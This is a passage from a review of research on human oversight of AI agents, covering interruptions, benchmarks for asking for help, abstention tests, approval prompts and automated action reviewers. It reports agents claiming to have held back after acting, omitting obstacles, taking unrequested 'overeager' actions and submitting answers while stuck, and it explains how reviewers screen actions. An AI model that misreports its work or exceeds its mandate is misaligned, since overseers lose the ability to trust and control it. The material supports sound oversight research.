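Whether stepping in helps depends on what the agent does with the new information. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterruptBench, a test built from 165 tasks on websites that included a forum, a map and an online shop. For each task, a model wrote a flawed first request and a later message that fixed it. The messages were additions, which supplied a missing detail; revisions, which corrected a wrong one; or retractions, which removed an unnecessary condition. The message arrived 60% of the way through the run. The table compares the share of tasks completed without and with the message, and gives the average change in the number of tokens the agent wrote after an addition.

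| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction | Extra tokens (addition) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% | 138 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% | 671 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% | 1,699 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% | 186 |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% | 38 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% | 89 |

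Agents that adapted usually did so quickly. After an addition, Opus had completed 50% of the tasks within 10 further actions and 55% within 30. Over the same span, Sonnet went from 40% to 44% and Haiku from 33% to 38%. If a correction hasn't led to success after about ten actions, the person who sent it should probably stop the run, at least on tasks of this length.

The extra tokens came largely from failures. In the 99 tasks that Haiku failed both with and without the addition, it wrote an average of 2,624 more tokens with the addition. Revisions and retractions often saved tokens. Opus wrote 785 fewer after a revision and 1,061 fewer after a retraction, presumably because it would otherwise have kept searching for something that didn't exist. Mistral, however, wrote 1,146 more after a revision.

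In one failed run, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. The agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the map's form, so it reported times for the wrong route. In a successful run, it changed the form and recalculated the route before answering. Voice assistants make similar errors. *EchoChain* (2026), a test of these assistants, includes one that accepts a user's new limit on caffeine and still recommends a caffeinated drink. Others forget conditions from before the interruption, or answer the interruption and never return to the original request.

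The effect of a message's timing is less clear. Opus completed 47% of tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came four fifths of the way through, while DeepSeek fell from 30% to 24%. Zou and colleagues conclude that weaker models cope worse with late messages. However, most of the results they list for Haiku are identical to DeepSeek's, site by site, which looks like a copying error, so the evidence for this is weaker than it seems.

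InterruptBench also can't show how much harm the interruption itself does, because no agent received the complete request at the start. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) comes closer to measuring this for programming. A simulated user began with incomplete instructions, revealed the rest gradually and criticised the work along the way. The strongest models solved roughly half as many tasks as they did working alone on the same set, and used many more tokens. A user who already knows what they want should therefore give the full request at the start, even if the agent accepts messages later.

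### Interrupting a model's reasoning

Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a person may also want to step in while they reason. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted open models such as Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B as they reasoned about mathematics and programming problems. They tried a forced stop, a request to hurry, and an update that changed the problem.

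After a forced stop, the answers were generally better the longer the model had already reasoned. But a model stopped early often continued reasoning inside its answer, which could become ten times as long, so the stop saved less time than the user might expect. When told to hurry, models sometimes dropped their reasoning altogether and gave a wrong answer, which accounted for over 90% of the new errors. Giving the model new information while it was working reduced accuracy the most, by up to 60% when the update came late. In about 80% of the resulting errors, the model failed to check the new information and work it into its reasoning. A short added instruction removed the problem on the easier mathematics problems and reduced it on the harder ones.

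The main experiments used open models because commercial services don't let outsiders insert text into a model's reasoning. On those services, a user's message generally has to wait until the current model call ends, unless the software cancels the call and starts another. The models tested are also old by now, so the percentages matter less than the kinds of failure.

### Handing back work that a person has changed

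People often change the work itself instead of sending a message. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found user edits in 59% of the programming sessions collected by Baumann and colleagues. *SWE-Touch* also tested how agents respond to such edits by having a simulated user change the code during 200 repair tasks. When the agent reached the relevant part of a program, the simulated user changed about seven lines and sent a message about it. The edits looked plausible but were deliberately wrong, and the task would fail if they stayed.

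| Model | Solved alone | Solved with the user's edits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% |

The nine models lost an average of 7.7 percentage points. The two strongest lost less than two points each, so conflicting edits are no longer much of an obstacle for the best agents, and newer models probably cope at least as well. But Opus used 38% more tokens to achieve its result. Success when working alone also poorly predicted how the other models ranked, with MiniMax M2.7 falling from third place to eighth. A company that expects its staff to take over work from a model and hand it back should test for that separately.

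In 63.3% of the failed runs, the user's conflicting code was still there at the end. Some agents hadn't noticed the change, and others had deferred to it. Agents that did replace the code sometimes failed because they didn't test the new version properly.

Deferring isn't always a mistake, though. When a clerk lowers a refund from $120 to $90, the agent should normally assume the clerk had a reason, even though the written policy sets it at $120. In Tan and colleagues' test, the user was always wrong and the original task was right, so an agent that overrode every edit would have done well. They scored only the final code, so an agent got no credit for noticing the conflict and asking the user.

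## Getting the model to ask at the right moment

An agent that notices a conflict between a clerk's edit and the written policy can ask the clerk instead of choosing between them. This is escalation, the model's own decision to stop and ask a person. It could spare people much of the watching that intervention requires, but only if the model asks when it needs help and otherwise keeps working.

### Asking too much and guessing silently

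The kitchen shop gains little from its agent if the agent asks a clerk about all 400 refund requests a day. But if it never asks, it will sometimes guess which of two blenders a customer means, and the clerk will see a fluent email with no sign that the agent guessed. Silent guessing is harder to correct than asking too often, because clerks will soon complain about needless questions, while a wrong guess may go unnoticed for weeks.

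A designer might use the model's confidence to decide when to ask. By Horvitz's method, the shop should pay without asking when a refund is at least 98.5% likely to be due. This works only if the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that the model is right about 99% of the time when it reports 99%. Suppose it reports 99% for 300 of the day's requests. Asking about all of them would cost $900. If the model is calibrated, paying without asking will result in about three refunds that aren't due, at a cost of $600. If it's right on only 93% of them, there will be 21 wrong payments, at a cost of $4,200.

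Calibration alone isn't enough to decide when the model should ask. A model that reports 95% confidence on every request and is right on 95% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which requests to ask about.

### A test with planted gaps

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice that they lack information. The researchers took 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks from existing tests and planted 1,131 gaps in them, three to five per task. About 42% of the gaps are missing facts, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that doesn't define "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one for countries in the Middle East, a region people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a question about northern California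 schools that names southern ones.

An agent can rarely fill these gaps by guessing. The researchers kept a task only if models solved it at most 5% of the time without help and at least one model solved it around 90% of the time when given all the missing details.

Most of the gaps appear only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could read the database and its documentation, but 11% when it could see only the request. A single round of questions at the start would therefore miss most of them.

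The agent can call a tool named `ask_human` at any time. A language model stands in for the human and compares the question with a list of the planted gaps. If the question is about one of them, the tool returns the missing detail. If it is about two, the tool still answers only one. It returns "irrelevant question" for anything else, including very broad questions. The tool wrongly rejected about 9% of valid questions when checked against human judgments, so an agent sometimes had to rephrase.

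### Scoring the questions

Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1, which combines two shares. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent asked about. Precision is the share of its questions that were about a gap. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. In the researchers' example, an agent working on a task with five gaps finds four of them, or 80%, but asks 50 questions to do it. Only 8% of the questions are relevant, so its score is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%. If the agent had found the same four gaps with five questions, it would have scored 80%.

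Ask-F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not match the relative costs of unnecessary questions and missed gaps. Suppose a task has four gaps. One agent asks 20 questions and finds all four, and another asks two questions and finds two. The first scores 33% and the second 67%, yet only the first can complete the task. If a question costs $3 and a wrong result $200, the first agent costs $60 and the second $206. A designer should look at precision and recall separately and weight them by these costs.

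### What the models did

The researchers gave each model three attempts at every task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Model | Tasks | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% | 44% |
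| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% | 32% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Programming | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 | Programming | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Programming | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% | 33% |

Success fell this far partly because an agent must fill every gap to complete a task. If its misses are independent, an agent with a 61% chance of finding each of four gaps finds all four in about 14% of attempts. With a 90% chance, it would find all four in about 66% of attempts. Noticing gaps moderately more often can therefore improve results greatly.

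The models did worse on programming. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models fill gaps in programming tasks with the usual pattern, whereas a term specific to one company's database looks more obviously undefined.

Each model family failed differently. The GPT models asked only one or two questions per task and acted on wrong assumptions, for example by searching for any badge when the request was for mentorship badges. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad to get an answer. Claude explored at length, using up to five times as many tokens as the others, but often didn't take the decisive step.

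The researchers also report that in 45% of one category of failures, Claude recognized that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because it comes from nine of 20 database failures in a version of the test where the model had no way to ask. When the model had a tool for asking, this happened in eight of 20.

### Training and newer models

Models can learn to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, on 120 database tasks and 120 programming tasks. The model earned 0.3 points for each question about a planted gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a run, it also earned up to one point, in proportion to the share of gaps it had found. *HiL-Bench*, a summary of the work (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), reports that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks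 and 17 on programming tasks. The model also solved more tasks, and training on one kind of task improved its questions on the other. The researchers tested each version on only 30 new tasks per kind, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The points determine when a question is worth the person's time. In a task with four gaps, finding one earns 0.55 points in total and a useless question loses 0.1, so asking raises the expected score whenever the chance of finding a new gap is above about 15%. A company whose reviewers are very busy could raise the penalty.

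Models released since then do much better. On the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, as of 5 December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 62.0%. The scores appear to be the share of tasks solved, with margins of error of four or five points. They aren't directly comparable with the original results, because Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% on the leaderboard but 24% in those results. The best score on the leaderboard is about twice that of Opus 4.6 on the same list, and close to what the earlier models achieved with all the details supplied.

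These scores don't show how many needless questions the new models asked. Every task contains gaps, so the test can't measure how often a model interrupts someone when nothing is missing. The simulated person also always knows the answer and replies at once.

### Choosing from a short list of actions

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's confidence into a rule for when to ask, with a guarantee. Ren, Dixit and colleagues applied it to robots in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), which introduced a planner called KnowNo. If someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter holds a metal bowl and a plastic one, the robot should ask which bowl they mean.

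At the kitchen shop, the method would work like this:

1. For each of 99 old requests with a known correct action, the model gives a probability to every possible action, such as a refund, a replacement or a refusal. The developer records the probability that it gave to the correct one.
2. The developer sorts the 99 numbers. To be right at least 90% of the time, the shop uses the tenth-lowest as its cutoff. Suppose this is 0.22.
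3. For a new request, the software keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.22.
4. If one action remains, the agent takes it. Otherwise it asks a clerk.

If the model gives a refund a score of 0.90, the agent issues the refund. If it gives a refund 0.70 and a replacement 0.25, both options remain, and the clerk gets a short question with those two choices.

The method is guaranteed to keep the correct action at least 90% of the time if the new request is of the same kind as the old ones. In that case, its correct action's probability is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so the chance that it is among the ten lowest, and therefore below the cutoff, is at most 10%. With *n* old cases and an acceptable error rate of *e*, the cutoff is the *k*th lowest of the old cases' correct-action probabilities, where *k* is *e*(*n* + 1) rounded down.

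This holds even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated. The cutoff will then be low, so several actions will usually remain and the agent will ask the person more often.

The guarantee holds only if the new requests resemble the old ones, so a new refund policy or a wave of fraud can break it. The clerk must also choose correctly, and the correct action must be on the list, which is why KnowNo includes a "none of these" option. Five decisions that are each right 90% of the time could all be right only 59% of the time, so a run with several decisions needs a guarantee for the whole run. KnowNo provides this by calibrating on complete sequences of steps.

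The 90% is also an average over all requests, including those where the agent asks. If the agent acts alone on 80% of requests and all the errors are among them, it's wrong on 12.5% of the actions it takes alone. If it acts alone on 20%, it could be wrong on half of them. The shop should measure the error rate separately for requests that never reach a clerk, and for expensive items such as ovens.

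The method is most useful when a designer can list the possible actions. It helps less with the gaps in HiL-Bench tasks, because a model that fails to detect that "quick pit stops" is undefined will assign high probability to a database query based on its own definition.

### Deciding again at every step

A model's chance of success can also change during a run. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) proposes a Bayesian rule that updates an estimate of this chance with each new piece of evidence as the model writes, such as how uncertain it was about its last word. If the estimate falls too low, the task is handed to a stronger model.

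The simplest version compares the cost of handing over now with the cost of finishing without help. It uses five quantities:

- *b*, the chance that the model succeeds if it continues
- *q*, the chance that the helper succeeds
- *g*, the cost of handing over
- *r*, the cost of the work that the model still has to do
- *L*, the loss from a wrong result

Handing over costs *g* + (1 − *q*)*L* on average, and continuing costs *r* + (1 − *b*)*L*. The model should hand over when

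*b* < *q* − *g*/*L* + *r*/*L*

If a clerk who is always right takes over a refund for $3, a wrong refund costs $200, and little work remains, the threshold is 98.5%, the same as under Horvitz's method. If the clerk is right only 95% of the time, the threshold falls to 93.5%.

This version tends to hand over too soon because it doesn't account for waiting for more evidence. In Shaikh's simulation, the model started with a 60% chance of success and the first threshold was 83%, so it handed over 62% of tasks after a single word fragment. A better version works backwards from the end of the task and compares handing over now with continuing for one more step. It reduced the share of tasks handed over from 68% to 40% and raised the share of correct final answers from 93.4% to 96.0%.

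Both versions depend on calibration. Shaikh proves that, at the simple threshold, an inaccurate estimate adds a cost of at most *L* times the average gap between the estimated and true chances of success. An average gap of five percentage points could cost the shop up to $10 per request, more than three times the price of asking a clerk every time. Shaikh concludes that developers should improve the estimate before refining the rule.

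Errors the model makes with confidence do the most damage. When 30% of the failing tasks in the simulation looked like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the model handed over 37% of tasks instead of 47%, although it needed more help.

Shaikh also tried a simplified rule with a fixed threshold on 257 programming tasks, using a small and a larger version of the model Qwen2.5-Coder. The small model solved 62% alone. With the rule, it handed over 37% of the tasks to the larger one, on average less than a third of the way through its answer, and the pair solved 75%. This took 30% fewer tokens than letting the small model finish every answer before deciding whether to hand over. The saving in money would be smaller, because it comes from cutting short the cheaper model's answers. The estimate was only moderately informative, correctly ranking a task the small model would solve against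 one it wouldn't about 76% of the time.

### When the helper is a person

Shaikh's helper is another model, which takes over and finishes the task. A person more often answers a question and lets the agent continue. The agent then still has to do the remaining work, so *r* appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The model should ask when

*b* < *q* − *g*/*L*

where *q* is now the chance that the model succeeds after it gets the answer. A perfect answer is worth little if the model would probably fail anyway.

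A person can also help with different problems than a stronger model can. In Shaikh's test, the larger model failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that the small one had failed. It had more ability but no additional information, whereas a clerk may be able to supply only the missing information. An agent can't tell from a single estimate of success which kind of help it needs. It should ask a person when it lacks a fact or a preference, and hand over to a stronger model when it has all the information but the problem is too hard.

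The burden of answering a question also varies much more for a person than for a stronger model. It depends on what the clerk is doing, how many questions have already arrived and how much the clerk must read before answering. A stronger model can read the whole trace in seconds, but a clerk needs the question, the choices and the relevant facts on one screen. The agent could collect minor questions and ask them together, but it should ask immediately if the answer affects most of the remaining work.

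A run can continue while it waits for an answer, just as it can during a review. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can ask a question in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If nobody responds, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for an answer before making consequential decisions.

The predictor trained on CowCorpus learned when people tend to intervene, but a rule for asking has to identify when the model is likely to be wrong. To build that rule, the shop needs past runs with verified outcomes, including runs where nobody intervened.

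### When the right choice is not to act

Sometimes the agent should refuse or ask before doing anything, because the action would be wrong or harmful. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In each pair, one task is sound and the other differs by a single change that makes acting a mistake, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that disagree. An agent passes only if it completes the first and holds back on the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, so the test penalizes needless caution as well as recklessness.

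The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, models acted correctly on 80.6% of the sound tasks and held back on 59.1% of the others. They were best at noticing that they lacked a necessary tool, passing 67% of those pairs on average, and worst at noticing conflicting evidence, passing 28%.

The models declined about 63% of the time on tasks that involved actions such as sending an email or deleting a file, and 62% on tasks that only required a report. A designer therefore can't assume that a model will be more cautious when its actions have consequences.

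When the agent should have held back, its runs ended in four ways:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and clearly refused or asked | 59.9% |
| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Held back without clearly saying so | 17.8% |
| Went ahead, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

The last outcome is rare but especially harmful, because the person believes that nothing has happened. In a related failure, the user asked to cancel a flight and book a new one, but gave contradictory conditions for the new flight. Seven models cancelled the original flight before pointing out the contradiction, which left the user with no flight. In 74% of the failures where the warning sign appeared only during the work, the agent had already received it in a tool's output and continued anyway.

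More capable models didn't reliably do better. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at holding back, but newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at holding back. The newest model tested was GPT-5.5, and the large gains on HiL-Bench since then suggest that current models would score higher on these tasks too. A model generated the tasks and environments, although three human reviewers judged 94% to 98% of a sample to be well designed.

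If an action can't be undone, the designer can use software to enforce the order of steps. The booking system could block the cancellation of a flight until the agent has found a replacement that meets the user's conditions. At the shop, the payment tool could stay locked until the agent has read the order record and confirmed that it matches the complaint.

### Obstacles that the model doesn't mention

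A model can also run into an obstacle and work around it without mentioning it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests, the two new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

For the person, this has much the same effect as a silent guess. If the shop's agent can't open the customer's photograph and approves the refund without it, the clerk will probably assume that the agent saw the cracked jug. Standing instructions can require the agent to end each run with a list of what it couldn't do and what it assumed instead. But the agent can leave something out of that list. The software records every tool call, so it can compare the failed calls with the list and send the clerk any that the agent didn't mention.

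## Approving actions one at a time

The software shows an approval prompt before every action of a certain kind, such as running a command or making a payment, whether or not the model has detected a problem. Programming agents have relied heavily on these prompts. If the kitchen shop's developer asks an agent to tidy up the website's product photographs, the agent may request permission to run a script, delete some files, install a tool and publish the result, all within a few minutes.

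### What the person has to judge

Most approval prompts show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs. This gives people little information for judging the command. For example, `rm -rf photos/old` deletes one folder of old photographs, but with an extra space, `rm -rf photos/ old` deletes all the photographs. Someone thinking about the layout of a web page could easily miss the difference.

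Reading a command carefully doesn't always reveal what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. User review was a contributing factor in 105 of the study's 290 incident reports. In 80 of those, actions had run without a prompt, often because users were tired of answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information. Incident reports leave out the sessions where nothing went wrong, so these counts don't show how risky it is to skip prompts or rely on them.

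In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 who answered the questions about prompts, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. Approval fatigue is this decline in attention as a person answers many prompts. It doesn't seem to affect all requests equally, since 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

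### What approval rates show

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts for individual actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gave the figure as 93% in March. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve actions by reflex.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence that users approve by reflex, because most of the actions may be fine. Suppose one proposed action in 1,000 is dangerous, and users also refuse 3% of the harmless ones because they want the model to do something different. A user who catches every dangerous action will approve 96.9% of prompts, and a user who catches none will approve 97.0%. The approval rate therefore barely depends on how many dangerous actions users catch. The rise from 93% to 97% could be due to users clicking by reflex more often, or to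 better models proposing fewer unwanted actions.

The comparison with plans has a similar problem. People have more reasons to reject a plan than a command to run tests, because a plan contains many choices and rejecting it is a natural way to ask for a change.

Surveys give more direct evidence of inattention, though they depend on people's own accounts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about seven types of action. The share who said they often approved an action without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Overall, 64% said they did so for at least one type.

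Among developers who carefully read most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Reading the code afterwards can't make up for this, because a command that deletes a file or leaks a password may leave no trace in the code. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap after adjusting for how much people used agents. Approving without close review may still be reasonable if the agent can reach only a disposable copy of the project.

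### Fewer prompts

The simplest way to reduce prompts is a list of commands that the agent may run without asking. The shop's developer might allow the command that runs the website's tests, require a prompt for anything that publishes, and forbid deleting the order database. A short list of specific commands is fairly safe, but people tend to write broad rules. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Some of these rules allowed every command, and far more allowed any program in Python or a similar language, which Anthropic considers practically the same. A "don't ask again" button makes it easy to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, which Salerno and colleagues warn designers against because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

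A sandbox is an environment in which the agent can change only certain files and use only approved network connections. Most actions inside it don't need a person's approval, and the software requests approval only when the agent needs something outside. According to Anthropic, sandboxes are safe but take a lot of upkeep, because the developer has to configure each new capability and any network access weakens the isolation.

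People can also approve actions in groups, either by accepting a whole plan or by setting a standing rule for a category, such as spending money. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested standing rules on 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided whether to approve each action. For another, a model approved eight routine actions and sent the person the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. The last group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories before the day began.

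| How permissions worked | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model passes routine actions | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The standing rules did worst because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan added extra participants to this group after the random assignment, and the difference between this group and the group with the model wasn't statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, nothing in the results suggests that people examine the remaining prompts more critically when they have fewer routine ones to handle.

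### An automated reviewer

An automated reviewer is a second model that decides whether each action may go ahead. In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* described screening actions by risk as something found only in academic work, although Anthropic and OpenAI had both released something very similar that spring.

Anthropic's version, auto mode, lets the agent read files and edit the current project without a check. Most other actions go to the reviewer, which starts with a quick yes-or-no check that errs on the side of blocking. If that check flags an action, the reviewer reasons about the case before deciding. Anthropic tested the March version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents and on 52 real "overeager" actions, which had gone further than the user wanted. The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions, and adding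 the reasoning stage cut that to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true share could be from about 9% to 30%.

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to allow a blocked action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, if the shop's manager writes "sort out her account", the agent might delete the account, and the reviewer could take the message as permission.

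OpenAI combines a reviewer with a sandbox. According to its documentation, *Auto-review*, the agent keeps the same limits on files and network access, and only requests to cross them go to the reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that out of 10,000 typical actions, 9,280 stay within the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer. The reviewer refuses seven, and in three cases the agent stops to ask the user. With manual approval, the agent would have stopped to ask about 200 times as often.

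### When the decision comes back to the person

According to Anthropic's product documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, when auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and usually tries a safer way. The user sees a notification and can approve the action by hand. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software pauses auto mode and starts prompting the user again. If the user approves the action in the prompt, auto mode resumes. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, but the session total keeps growing until it reaches 20.

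These limits separate persistent trouble from bad luck quite well. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a run would need about 5,000 harmless actions on average to collect 20 mistaken blocks, and three in a row would almost never happen by chance. Repeated blocks usually mean that the reviewer lacks information, for example that a certain server belongs to the company, but they can also mean that the agent keeps trying to do something it shouldn't. The person has to work out which, possibly after not following the run for hours. In Yan's experiment, people approved 46% of the unrequested actions that a model had sent back to them. Under these limits, a careless approval also switches the automatic checks back on.

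The limits count blocked actions regardless of how serious they are. If the reviewer wrongly allows a disastrous command, the person is never asked about it. For actions that always need a human decision, a company can write a rule that triggers a prompt in every mode. A user can also tell the agent not to publish anything, and the reviewer will enforce that. But Anthropic warns that the instruction can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation, so a rule that forbids the action is more dependable.

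Some runs have nobody available to approve actions. In March, Anthropic's software ended such a run when the run reached the limit. The software now refuses the action and lets the agent continue, so the owner of an overnight run should check in the morning for work the agent couldn't do.

### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Measuring how many dangerous commands people stop requires knowing which commands are dangerous, so Anthropic planted them. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what it presented as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

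Testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow from the totals:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Both judged the same commands, so auto mode can't have scored higher by getting easier ones. They disagreed on 806 commands, and auto mode was right on 800 of them. If they had been equally good, each would have been right on about 403, so chance can't explain the result.

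The table also shows that the testers would have added little to auto mode. If either could stop a command, the two together would have caught 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89% for auto mode alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like approval fatigue, but testers who clicked quickly would have reached 50 prompts sooner, so the later group may have contained more of them unless the timing of the planted command was random. Testers also approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early on, so long sessions can't explain most of the failures, although testers may well have brought the habit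 of clicking "yes" from their normal work.

### Would developers do better on their own code?

The testers had little reason to worry about the project, because it wasn't theirs. They may also have correctly assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. A developer whose own database is at stake has more to lose and a better idea of which commands are unusual. But that developer may also have a deadline and have answered thousands of prompts over several months. The 13.6% could be too low or too high for people doing their own work, and we can't tell from the study which it is.

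Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the result could mean that about one person in seven reads carefully, or that everyone reads about one prompt in seven. Choosing better reviewers could help in the first case but wouldn't help much in the second.

"Clearly dangerous" commands mainly test whether people are paying attention. In real work, it is often harder to judge whether the user wanted the action. For example, deleting a folder is a mistake only if somebody needs it. The 52 overeager actions in the March test were closer to this kind of case, and some were included because an employee had refused them. Auto mode missed 17% of the 52.

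Anthropic's account of the experiment also leaves out how often testers or auto mode refused ordinary commands. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-alarm rate from March makes excessive blocking an unlikely explanation for auto mode's result, but that rate comes from other data and an earlier version.

Yan's participants did far better, blocking almost 60% of unrequested actions when asked to approve every step. However, they saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and seven of those were for unrequested actions. A programmer sees hundreds of commands, and hardly any are dangerous, so a catch rate measured with one kind of prompt can't simply be applied to the other. Anthropic's experiment does show that people can overlook even an obvious danger most of the time when it appears among routine requests. If someone checking refunds overlooked bad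 ones about as often, the checks would lose the shop money.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data with the company. A model graded how much harm each session had done and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

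These figures are observational, and they describe only flagged sessions. Suppose 100 sessions in each mode caused serious harm, but the safety systems flagged 1,600 manual sessions and 4,200 auto-mode sessions. The rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the same number of sessions caused serious harm. This could happen if, for example, blocked attempts in auto mode cause the systems to flag many sessions that end harmlessly. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to report serious harm as a share of all sessions in each mode.

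Users also choose the mode, and some go back to approving actions by hand for their riskiest work. In Anthropic's interviews with customers, an engineer at the software company Gusto describes doing this for anything that touches live systems. Manual sessions may therefore include more work in which a mistake can do serious harm, however it is reviewed. The results are consistent with auto mode being safer, but they are much weaker evidence than the experiment.

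### Replacing most prompts

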